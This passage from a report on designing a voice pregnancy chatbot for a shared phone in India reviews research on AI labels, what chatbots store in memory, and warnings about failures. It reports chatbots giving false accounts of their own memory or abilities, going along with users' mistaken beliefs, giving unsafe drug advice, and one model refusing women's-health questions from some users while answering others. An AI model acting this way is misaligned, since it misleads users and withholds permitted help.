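### A forwarded voice message

Suppose the company adds a spoken label, "This audio was made with AI", to the answer about iron tablets. The aunt, who is also pregnant and has the same tablets from her clinic, plays the message in the family group. Her response depends on how she understands the label, and if the chatbot's advice was wrong, each interpretation leads to a different result.

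| What the aunt concludes | If the advice is to keep taking the tablets, which is right | If the advice is to stop, which is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A computer made the voice, so the advice still needs checking | She asks the ASHA and keeps taking them | She asks the ASHA and keeps taking them |
| The message is a fake | She may stop taking them | She ignores it and keeps taking them |
| A computer doesn't make mistakes | She keeps taking them | She stops taking them |

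The label is accurate in all six cases, but only the first reading protects her whatever the advice is. She might also conclude that someone has copied a real doctor's voice, or that her niece is passing on rubbish. A neighbour may later forward a recording of herself claiming that iron tablets make a baby too big to deliver. It has no label because a real person said it. If the aunt has learned that fakes come with labels, she has a new reason to believe her neighbour.

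People can't reliably tell whether a voice is AI-generated by listening closely. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted fake speech about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In another study, people were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated, and they mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's in about 80% of cases. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* often made the opposite mistake and thought that human recordings were artificial.

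The company knows that a computer made its own recording, so its label will be right. A messaging service that tried to label everyone's recordings would need detection software, and *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) warns that all such detectors mark some genuine speech as fake. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 forwarded recordings are made with AI, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would label 45 AI recordings correctly and about 48 human ones wrongly. More than half of its labels would be false, and the mislabelled recordings could include a mother's real message about a missing child.

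### Choosing the words, the place and the symbol

"Made with AI" is short, accurate and neutral, and it suits content whose truth nobody has checked. In the American experiments, the label "manipulated" lowered belief more than the plain AI label did, and so did adding "could mislead people" to the AI label. Either wording is better once someone has established that a message is deceptive, but both would be untrue and harmful on correct health advice. More detail helps when AI did only part of the work. If a doctor wrote the advice and a program read it aloud, the company can say so on the label, and listeners will have less reason to assume that AI invented the advice.

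For the chatbot's own answers, the company could replace "AI" with a word the aunt knows and add something she can do:

> A computer made this recording. Ask an ASHA before you start or stop any medicine.

This leaves open whether the advice is true and steers her towards the first row of the table. Nobody has tested the wording, and it could fail if she has no ASHA to ask or stops her tablets while she waits for a visit.

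The placement of a label affects whether people notice it. In *Human or AI?*, a study of 2,472 people, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) added two AI-made posts to copies of Canadians' own Facebook feeds. A small label had no meaningful effect. Among people who saw it, 39% agreed that the labelling was effective, the same share as among people who saw no label. The share was 60% among people shown a screen that covered the post until they removed it. The screen also cut the share who remembered seeing one of the posts from 67% to 43%, but it didn't make those who saw the posts any more doubtful. All the participants used Facebook on a desktop computer, so the study excluded anyone who has only a phone.

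A full-screen warning therefore suits content that a platform wants fewer people to see. For ordinary content, a label next to the picture is less of a nuisance, provided people can find it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of social media platforms, found that only 60% of AI labels on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. The others were in the post's description.

Companies should put a spoken label at the start of audio made with AI. A written note beside the message is no use to someone who can't read it, and it may disappear when someone forwards the file. But listeners will hear the same sentence before every answer and may stop paying attention to it. Putting the label at the end would be less tiresome, but some people might stop listening as soon as they have heard the advice.

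A symbol takes up little space and needs no translation, which makes it attractive for people who can't read. However, a symbol that uses the letters "AI" still has to be read, and many Hindi readers don't know the Latin alphabet well. The British trial used its icon together with a sentence, so it can't show whether anyone would understand the icon alone. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs with different wording, colours, icons, positions and levels of detail on 911 people. The labels made people more likely to think that content came from AI, but how much people trusted a label depended on its design.

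A picture of a robot might be easier to recognise than letters, but it could suggest a toy or a machine that never makes mistakes. Until someone tests a symbol like this with people like the aunt, it can only support the spoken words. An ASHA could teach its meaning by pointing to it on a phone while the recording plays, and the company could check a few weeks later whether people remember what it means.

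## Telling users what the chatbot remembers

Suppose a woman asks a pregnancy chatbot about bleeding, then deletes her voice message so that her husband won't hear it. The chatbot has also saved a note about the message, and deleting the message doesn't remove the note. Two days later, her husband uses the same chat to check a vaccine date. The chatbot answers him, then asks aloud whether the bleeding has stopped.

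A notice saying "this service remembers what you say" would not have prepared her for this. People use the word "memory" for several different things, and deleting one of them often leaves the others in place.

### Where her words go

A language model doesn't remember earlier questions by itself. Each time the wife speaks, the chatbot's software sends the model her new question along with earlier messages from the same conversation, so she can ask "How many should I take?" without mentioning iron tablets again. The provider decides how much of the conversation the software sends. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes an imitation of ChatGPT that used the last seven messages with memory on and only the newest with memory off.

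A saved memory is a note about the user, such as "User is five months pregnant", which the chatbot stores and uses in later conversations. A chatbot can also draw on past chats without saving a separate note for each fact. The software searches old conversations, or a summary of them, and gives the model whatever seems relevant. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024 and began drawing on past chats a year later. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version that builds its summary in the background from many conversations.

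Providers also keep records (logs) for purposes such as finding faults. They may use chats to train later models, which adjusts the models' internal numbers rather than adding a note about the user.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes what users could delete as of late October 2026. The last entry in the table follows from how training works, not from OpenAI's description.

| What ChatGPT keeps or uses | What the user can do | What remains |
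|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Delete the chat | Any saved memory that came from it |
| Saved memories | Delete the memory | The chat where she first mentioned the fact |
| Information from past chats | Turn off the use of chat history | The chats and any saved memories (the information itself may take 30 days to go) |
| The memory summary | Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | The chats, which ChatGPT may draw on again if someone turns memory back on |
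| Logs of deleted saved memories | Wait | The logs, for up to 30 days |
| Chats for training | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Whatever a model has already learned |

To remove one fact completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to raise a subject but deletes nothing. Someone who hears the menu read aloud could easily think that deleting and this option do the same thing. The memory controls are also three menus deep, and even some ASHAs struggle with layered menus.

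A temporary chat avoids much of this because it creates no memories, but the user has to know about it and choose it before she starts talking. Other companies' products may work differently, so the pregnancy chatbot's company would need to make its own version of this table and add a row for the phone. On a messaging app, the wife's questions and the spoken answers stay in the chat until someone deletes them, and doing so doesn't necessarily remove the company's copy.

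### What researchers found in saved memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe and the United States, who had donated their data. ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". The researchers searched for set words, so they may have missed some requests, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

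Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28% of the memories, and 35% of participants had health information stored. The 35% probably leaves out the 15 people who had no saved memories, because the paper also reports that 91% of participants had personal data in memory, which is possible only if "participants" means the other 65. In that case, about 23 people would have had health information stored. The 28% is also approximate, because a language model classified the memories and agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time on average.

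Most of the notes matched what people had typed, but a model that checked them against each user's history rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One participant had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Similarly, a woman who asks about bleeding on a neighbour's behalf could end up with a note saying that she has the bleeding herself.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied countries closer to the household's. They found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations from the collection that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had gathered in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also found that ChatGPT had saved 95% of 7,051 memory entries from 766 users without a direct request, almost the same share as in the first audit.

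Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the entries contained health information, but this figure may be too high. Almost two-thirds of those entries mainly recorded someone's age, sex or occupation as background to a health question. The same software also scored each entry for privacy risk and put 82% in the lowest category, which the researchers had defined as containing no personal health data. That would leave only 18% with any. About 2% of all entries concerned stigmatised matters, including reproductive and mental health, but even one of these could do serious harm if the wrong person in the household read it.

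Both audits are hard to reconcile with what OpenAI tells users. OpenAI states on one help page that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Another page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". *Memory in ChatGPT* is more accurate because it adds that ChatGPT may also save useful details by itself. A careful reader could therefore conclude either that ChatGPT saves details without being asked or that it doesn't.

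Both audits cover only ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, and everyone in them was skilled enough to export an archive of their own data. By September 2026, the memory summary had replaced that list as the default. Zaman and Hoque note that users no longer see individual entries by default and that the data export no longer seems to include them. So outsiders would find it hard to repeat the count for the current system.

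### What users think happens

People who use chatbots every day also misunderstand their memory. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly well-educated people in their twenties. Some thought memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought the company added their chats to the model's general knowledge, where strangers might come across them. A third group thought a program picked out important points and stored them separately, which is close to how saved memories work. The rest said they didn't know, and even an AI researcher had never used the feature.

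These beliefs lead to different mistakes. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation may say things she would otherwise keep to herself, while someone who thinks everything goes into a public model may not ask at all. Users who know where the memory controls are may still not trust them. One participant with a software background could delete a memory on the screen but doubted that the company would remove it from its database.

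Some people make the opposite mistake and expect a chatbot to remember when it can't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports on a search of 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that had no memory of earlier sessions. In eight of them, the user expected it to recall a previous conversation. One user explained that their laptop had died halfway through a discussion of physics, and the chatbot asked whether they would like to continue, as though it could recall the discussion.

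In another five conversations, the user tried to wipe the session with a command, usually by typing "clear". No such command existed, but the chatbot never told them so, and it answered one of them with "Understood!" and an offer of more help. Thirteen cases in more than 11,000 conversations can't show how common these beliefs are, since most people never put them into words. But a chatbot can confirm a false belief about its own memory, as it did in these cases. If the wife tells the pregnancy chatbot to forget something, it can easily reply "I have forgotten it" while the note is still stored.

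Users may also want memory without thinking much about its risks. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 young Americans to design a chatbot for emotional support. The participants wanted it to begin by asking about their ethnicity and family life, but rarely discussed what might happen to the answers.

### When several people use one phone

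Users with their own phones tend to worry about distant organisations. The American women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) had asked chatbots about reproductive health. They feared that their data would be hacked, sold or used to train AI, and six pointed out that the authorities could demand their chats through the courts. The wife has reason to worry about these things too, but the people she lives with are the most likely to hear her questions.

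For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave 13 college women in Lahore a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health to use for two weeks. Six of them shared a phone, and some deleted or archived their chats. The researchers note that women in such homes may have to appear open with their families while quietly keeping some things private. An empty chat could itself look suspicious, so deleting everything isn't always safest.

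Saved memories make this harder because they can bring back a subject after the user has removed every visible trace of it. The chatbot can also mix up people who share a phone. If the teenage niece asks about contraception, it may save the question as a fact about "the user" and mention it later to the wife or her husband. If the husband saw it, he would have a false reason to suspect his wife, and she could not explain it without exposing the niece. A child who picks up the phone for a game could also play an old answer by accident.

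Health workers may worry that the organisation they work with is monitoring their questions. The non-profit Khushi Baby introduced the ASHAs' chatbot, ASHABot. In a study of it, *ASHABot* (2024), several users liked being able to ask about subjects such as vaginal discharge without facing a male doctor. But a few held back their most sensitive questions because they suspected that Khushi Baby was monitoring them, as it had monitored their use of other apps. One typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she assumed that the male field worker who had shown her the chatbot was writing the replies.

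She was wrong about who was replying, but her general worry was reasonable, because people often read the logs of health chatbots. Shahnawaz and colleagues reviewed their participants' conversations throughout the study to catch errors, and they recommend telling users clearly who can see the logs. Telling an ASHA that her supervisor cannot hear the conversation, if that is true, would probably be more useful than any statement about servers.

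### Four ways to tell users about memory

A notice at sign-up has the clear advantage of coming before the chatbot has kept anything. India's data rules will also require such a notice where a company relies on consent. But on the household's phone, the notice plays to the husband, who set up the chat. Even if his wife hears it, she doesn't yet know what she will want to ask, and she may have forgotten the notice by the time she does.

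A notice at the moment of saving is easier to understand because it concerns something she has just said. Zaman and Hoque suggest a small message such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit it. ChatGPT already shows a notice for some saved memories, but in their tests it did not appear every time. Their message would suit someone who reads well and has her own phone, but the wife could not read it, and her husband or niece could see the name of her condition on the screen.

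Hadi Nezhad and colleagues showed the notice earlier. When a user of their imitation ChatGPT tried to send a name, address or other identifying detail, a panel opened beside the chat. It offered to disguise the detail and gave shortcuts to the memory and training controls. The ten people who tried it were computer science students in the United States, and people had to read to use the panel. It looked for identifying details but not health information. Removing the wife's name would protect her very little in a family where everyone knows whose voice is on the recording.

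A spoken version could ask permission before it saves anything. Several of Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted to decide what a chatbot would keep, and the researchers propose holding each new memory until the user approves it. But people tire of repeated questions. Someone who wants her answer quickly may say yes to all of them, and if her mother-in-law is listening, she may not feel free to answer either way. Asking is therefore practical only if the chatbot saves very few things.

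The third option is a spoken command, "What do you know about me?" Users don't have to read or navigate menus, and ChatGPT already accepts a similar typed question. But anyone using a shared phone can ask it. A husband who would never search through old messages could get a list of his wife's worries with one question. A secret code might stop him, but she would have to say it aloud or enter it without anyone watching, and she could lose access if she forgot it.

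The command also has to read from the stored records. If the language model composes the reply itself, it may leave things out or invent them. When a user says "Forget that", the chatbot should confirm the deletion only after the software has carried it out. In one of the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues studied, a chatbot promised to remind someone about a phone call in two days, although it had no access to a calendar.

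Leaving memory off by default protects the wife even if she never hears a notice, and it stops the chatbot from recording the niece's questions as facts about her aunt. But many people want a chatbot that remembers. All 14 Indian teenagers interviewed for *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) wanted it to store past conversations in some form, although one sometimes deleted chats from ChatGPT by hand. Without memory, the wife has to repeat how far along her pregnancy is in each new chat. If she has high blood pressure and forgets to mention it, she may get advice meant for someone healthy.

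Users of companion chatbots often value being remembered, but they also want some restraint. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports that users distinguished between a chatbot that uses what it knows and one that announces that it remembers, and that they wanted any use of memory to suit the moment. A person can usually see who is in the room before mentioning something private, but the pregnancy chatbot can't tell whether anyone besides the speaker is listening.

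For this household, the best choice seems to be memory off by default, with a short notice at the start of each session and a spoken command that anyone can use and that reveals nothing. Nobody has compared these four designs with people who share a phone, so this is a judgement about which failure would do more harm. Having to repeat a due date is a nuisance, but a wife could lose access to the phone, or suffer worse, if her husband learns about a question she meant to hide.

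But the phrase "memory off" can also mislead users. In ChatGPT, turning memory off doesn't delete past chats or change the separate training setting. If the pregnancy chatbot's company stops making notes but keeps every recording for years, it can't honestly tell the wife that the chatbot remembers nothing.

### Memory lines for the pregnancy chatbot

The lines have to describe what the service does, so the company must decide that first. In this version, the service saves no notes, never draws on past conversations and uses no recordings for training. It treats half an hour of silence as the end of a conversation and deletes its own copy of the conversation within an hour. The chatbot never raises an earlier subject by itself, in case someone else picks up the phone during the half-hour.

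Because the company deletes conversations so quickly, its staff can't check real ones for wrong vaccine dates. They can instead test the chatbot with their own questions, or study recordings from women who have agreed to this in person. The chatbot doesn't need memory to give emergency advice about bleeding.

In English, the opening message could then continue:

> Anyone who uses this phone can play your questions and the answers. You can delete them from the phone. We delete our own copy within an hour.

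The message takes about ten seconds. It mentions the phone first because her family could hear her messages there, and because that is the only copy she can delete herself. She may not know how to delete a voice message, so the chatbot should be able to explain it aloud, and an ASHA could show her. She might also take the last sentence to mean that her messages will disappear from the phone within an hour. If women make that mistake when the company tests the message, the company should leave that sentence out of the opening and use it only when someone asks.

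If anyone asks, "What do you know about me?", the answer would be:

> This service has no saved notes about you. It uses only what someone has asked here in the last half-hour.

The husband would hear the same words as his wife and learn nothing about her from them. A company that does let staff listen, or that passes mentions of bleeding to a nurse, would have to say so in the opening message.

Some women will still want the chatbot to remember how far along they are. The company could offer to save that one fact, which the household probably knows already:

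> Should this service remember the month your baby is due? Anyone who uses this phone could then find out. Say yes or no.

If she doesn't answer, the chatbot saves nothing. If she says yes, it should use the month of her pregnancy only when a question depends on it, and never to send cheerful updates. A woman who loses the pregnancy may not think to tell the chatbot, and she would then still get a message about her baby's eighth month.

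## Warning users in advance where the chatbot fails

Many chatbots display a short line such as "AI can make mistakes". The line applies equally to every answer, so it can't help the wife in the pregnancy example decide which answers to check. A more useful warning would name the questions the chatbot tends to get wrong and tell her what to do about them. The company has to find out where its chatbot fails before it can write such a warning.

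### The main kinds of failure

A language model can state an invented fact as fluently as a true one, and the invented fact is often an exact figure. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health statistics, such as its fertility rate. No model got more than 31% right in any language. When the questions were about Britain or the United States, the three strongest models got 66% to 79% right in English. In a larger test on all 54 African countries, one of the strongest models correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% about culture, but only 26% about statistics. The models apparently answered from memory, so a chatbot that looks figures up should do better.

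A chatbot that looks things up may also find an old page or one about somewhere else. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026 with multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When they answered in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The questions were about small details of particular articles, so the 79% doesn't predict accuracy on health questions. But the wife may also ask about local details, such as which day the nearest clinic gives vaccines, and these may not be online.

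Chatbots also tend to go along with what the user believes. The wife might ask, "I feel fine now, so I can stop the iron tablets, can't I?" Suzgun and colleagues tested something similar by slipping false details into their questions. Chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of these right, and the worst accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Some tasks are risky enough that people should not rely on a chatbot for them. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) had an AI model rate the safety of the 15,555 health conversations in their collection of ChatGPT chats from four countries. It rated about one in five as high-risk. The share was 8% to 12% for general health information but 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations.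 In 56 of them, ChatGPT had failed to refer the person to a professional or had played down how serious the problem was. A quarter included harmful treatment advice, such as doses of prescription drugs without safeguards.

These are a program's ratings of risk, not records of people who came to harm. The conversations end in February 2026, before the newest models, but until then the high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries.

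The closest real counterpart to the household's chatbot is a WhatsApp service for pregnant women and new mothers in India. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, which responds to danger signs with advice that experts wrote beforehand instead of composing its own. The researchers tested it on 150 invented cases in each of English, Hindi and Assamese. It advised people to seek care in 239 of the 270 cases that needed it. Most of the 31 it missed needed care the same day. Among immediate emergencies, it missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. In six more Hindi emergencies, it recommended care that day when the woman needed it at once. That is a good record for a chatbot, but a woman who is bleeding should seek care without waiting for its answer.

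### Accuracy in different languages

A warning that a chatbot works less well in someone's language is accurate for some models but not others. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tested factual knowledge in English and several Indian languages, and *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) tested small models on the same 20 patient cases in standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The table shows some of their results alongside those from *NaijaFacts*. The tests differ in difficulty, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

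| Test | Model | Correct in English | Correct in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian statistics | GPT-5.6 | 28% | Hausa 29%, Yorùbá 22% |
| Nigerian statistics | Qwen3 | 18% | Hausa 8%, Yorùbá 5% |
| Factual questions | Gemma4 31B | 62% | Hindi 67%, Tamil 57% |
| Factual questions | Sarvam 30B | 49% | Hindi 39%, Tamil 33% |
| Diagnoses | Llama3.1 8B | 80% | Nigerian Pidgin 65% |

Hindi speakers would get better answers than English speakers from one of these models and clearly worse answers from another. Sarvam is an Indian company, so a local developer doesn't guarantee good answers in Hindi either.

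The gap between languages can be dangerous in small models that run on cheap hardware without an internet connection. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), two Hausa speakers scored models' answers about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. A correct answer earned 2 points, a useless one 0 and a harmful one −1. Five small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, and one sometimes replied in Swahili. A leading commercial model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The study covers 128 answers, and the scorers often disagreed about which ones were harmful, but both rated the small models far below the commercial one. Two of the small models had extra medical training, which did not help them in Hausa.

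A chatbot's answers can be unsafe, incomplete or too long, as well as inaccurate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), 62.1% of a chatbot's answers in Nepali were accurate, but only 35.1% of conversations met every criterion, including those for safety, completeness and length.

A warning about language would not help the wife, because she speaks only Hindi. Even people who can switch languages would often gain little. The eight models averaged only 20% on Nigerian statistics in English. The company should instead test its chatbot in spoken Hindi, including the local dialect, and block any subject on which it does badly.

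### Accuracy for different people

Two people who ask the same question may also get different answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some from science exams and the rest about common misconceptions. Before each question, they inserted a short biography of the supposed user, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

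On questions about common misconceptions, all three models tested (GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B) were significantly less accurate when the user's biography described less education or weaker English. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 they could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most when the biography described someone with both little schooling and weaker English.

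Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from these users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects including women's health and reproductive anatomy, although it answered the same questions for other people.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The biographies were partly machine-written and tended towards caricature. People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but a saved memory could supply the same details without the user mentioning them.

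Two studies from September 2026 partly retest the finding on newer models. In *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models questioned simulated patients and then diagnosed them. The patients' way of talking varied while the medical facts stayed the same. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than for those with the most, and it also fell when their English was weaker. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found that 34 openly available models gave somewhat poorer writing help when the request was in less fluent English.

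The cause may differ from that in the MIT experiment, where the question stayed the same and only the description of the user changed. In *MedRoundsQA*, one patient with heart failure talked vaguely about eating too much salt, and the model investigated a stomach problem. When the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked the right questions. A good doctor would try to draw these details out of a patient who didn't volunteer them. On 60 hard cases, human doctors diagnosed 48% correctly, while five of the models averaged 27%.

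Real users may benefit even less from a chatbot than simulated ones. Mohamed and colleagues cite a trial with 1,298 people in which language models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

An average accuracy figure can therefore mislead the people who most need it. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly for people who express themselves fluently and 85% for everyone else. If nine in ten people in the company's test are fluent, it can truthfully report 94% accuracy. The wife would expect 6 wrong answers in 100 but get 15. The company should measure accuracy with women like her and leave any general average out of the message.

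### Risk cards against a one-line disclaimer

In a November 2026 experiment, Zhou, Tu and colleagues tested whether a more detailed warning works better than the usual "AI can make mistakes" (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026). They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 people saw only that sentence at the bottom of a chatbot's screen. The other 384 people first went through a series of cards.

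Each card named a risk, explained it briefly and showed an example of a bad reply to a health question, with the reason it was bad. Two groups saw cards about the general risks of language models, and two saw cards about risks in health. Within each pair, one group also read why the errors happen, for example because the model picks words by probability. Five seconds after each card appeared, people were asked how important it was and whether they already knew about the risk. Everyone then read the same five sample conversations, on high blood sugar, low mood, loneliness, knee pain and healthy eating.

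Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the single line and 2.73 with the cards. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining why errors happen had no clear further effect.

People did not feel more confident about deciding when to use AI, although the researchers had also expected them to. Average confidence was 3.97 with the line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance.

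The results varied with AI literacy, which the researchers measured with two questions about how language models work and how to treat their answers. Among people who saw only the line, those who knew least trusted AI most and felt surest about when to use it. The cards lowered this group's trust the most, but raised confidence only among people who knew more about AI. People who dislike thinking hard about problems were less confident after seeing the cards. These comparisons were exploratory, and only the link between AI literacy and confidence remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

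The comments help explain the averages. One person had thought some replies were fine until they read on the card what was wrong with them. Many said they would be careful and check important information, but Zhou and colleagues noticed that they rarely mentioned what they would check or how. Some drew the wrong lesson, including one who thought a card about privacy meant that AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

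Every group in the experiment got a warning, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has an effect of its own. All the participants read English, and more than half had a university degree. They answered the questions straight after seeing the cards, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

### Why lower trust is not better judgment

A warning that makes the wife doubt everything the chatbot says does not help her tell its right answers from its wrong ones. She might get the baby vaccinated on time when the chatbot wrongly says that the BCG vaccine can wait, but she might also stay at home with a severe headache when it rightly tells her to go to hospital.

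Zhou and colleagues did not measure behaviour. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment's data cannot be used to calculate overreliance or calibrated trust. The people whose trust fell may have become better at spotting bad advice, or they may simply have been put off AI.

Confidence is an imperfect measure of how well people can decide. The people who knew least were the most confident to begin with, so for some of them less confidence might have been an improvement. Average confidence stayed flat, which shows only that the cards didn't make people feel better able to decide.

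Even an accurate description of a weakness can be hard to use. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tried teaching people the patterns in a model's mistakes and concluded that matching a new question to a described pattern is difficult. A user who has been told "It makes mistakes with numbers" has to notice that her question is about a number. "Ask before you take a medicine" is much easier to apply because she can see the packet in her hand.

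People learn more from seeing a system fail than from being warned that it might. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance was high from the start, at 83% on the first trial of one experiment. It fell when participants learned after each question whether the AI had been right. Even then, a consistently unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer. People with little digital literacy will seldom get such feedback when they use a chatbot.

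### Earlier trials of disclaimers

Researchers had been testing general disclaimers before the risk cards. In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students in Canada a GPT-4 tutor (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). For some students, every reply ended with a reminder to check it. The first question was so hard that the tutor often gave bad advice. On that question, students' marks fell after they used the tutor, but their confidence in their answers rose. With the reminder, 42% left their original answer unchanged, compared with 36% without. This fits the researchers' conclusion that reminders may reduce overreliance, but the difference is small.

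In the same study, students who read a description of the tutor's goals expected it to be more helpful and were then more disappointed. The pregnancy chatbot opens by explaining that the service answers questions about pregnancy, which could raise expectations in the same way.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed reminder with 400 people who answered logic questions and estimated numbers from pictures. The reminder told them to verify the advice because the chatbot might not know their situation. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the reminder and the two other measures in the trial reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but generally did not make people better at relying on the right answers. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision. The trial's report expresses doubt that a fixed disclaimer keeps working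 over time and suggests showing one only where errors are especially common.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers can make people overconfident, but it relies on ratings from 52 mostly young and highly educated people. In the Penn State experiment, a small warning icon didn't reduce trust in false health claims. The participants in that experiment and in all these trials could read the warning.

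### Choosing which limits to mention

No trial has tested a short list of limits with people who read little, so the following rule is a judgement based on the studies above. A limit belongs in the opening message if the wife can recognise the situation from her own question, can do something about it, and could be seriously harmed without the warning. If the company can fix the failure, it should do that instead and keep the message short.

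| Failure | Can she recognise the situation? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an emergency | Yes, she can see the bleeding | Warn her at the start and tell her where to go |
| Wrong medicine or dose | Yes, she is asking about a medicine | Warn her at the start and again with the answer |
| Wrong clinic day or price | Yes, she is asking about a local place | Tell her to ask the ASHA, but only when the question comes up |
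| Invented vaccine date | No | Take dates from a schedule that doctors have checked |
| Agreeing with a mistaken belief | Rarely | Test leading questions and correct the software |
| Poor understanding of her Hindi | Sometimes | Test with local women before launch |

The chatbot's tendency to agree with the user is the hardest of these failures to warn about, because it can turn a small misunderstanding into a harmful decision. The company could advise the wife to ask "Should I stop the tablets?" instead of "I can stop the tablets, can't I?", but she would have to doubt her own belief before asking, which is a lot to expect of anyone. Warning her about medicines covers the most dangerous cases without requiring her to notice how she phrases the question.

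Advice can also be wrong for her in particular. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, an AI model rated conversations for safety. When it was also given what users had revealed in earlier chats, it rated about a quarter of the conversations it had called safe as unsafe for the person asking. The household's chatbot keeps no such history, so it should ask which month of pregnancy she is in and whether she has any illness before it answers a question that depends on either. Asking is more useful than warning her that the chatbot doesn't have this information.

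### Lines on limits for the pregnancy chatbot

The lines about who is answering and about memory leave roughly ten seconds of the half-minute recording for the chatbot's limits. In English, they could be:

> This service can miss an emergency. If you are bleeding or have a fit, go to hospital at once. This service can also be wrong about medicines. Ask an ASHA before you start or stop a medicine.

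These lines take slightly more than ten seconds and should come straight after the sentence about the computer, before the lines about memory. They leave out how a language model works, since the explanations on the risk cards had no clear effect. Doctors should choose which danger signs to include, because a list of ten would be complete but hard to remember. The company should still have the chatbot send women with danger signs to hospital, as the Indian service does. The warning is for the cases the chatbot misses and for women who would otherwise lose time by asking it.

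When the wife asks about a medicine, the chatbot should repeat the last sentence before it answers. This depends only on the subject, so the software doesn't have to judge whether a particular answer is doubtful. If she asks which day the clinic gives vaccines, it could reply:

> This service does not know your clinic's days. Ask your ASHA.

Some women advised to go to hospital will pay for a journey they didn't need, and others will have no transport at night. The medicine line could also do harm if a woman with a bad reaction to a drug keeps taking it until the ASHA's next visit, so doctors need to check that line too.

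Warning users about two limits might also make them think everything else is safe, just as labels on some posts can make people trust the unlabelled ones. The wife could learn both warnings and still trust whatever the chatbot tells her about food or sleep. The company can test for this by playing women a wrong answer on a subject the message doesn't mention and asking what they would do.

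## Showing doubt about a particular answer

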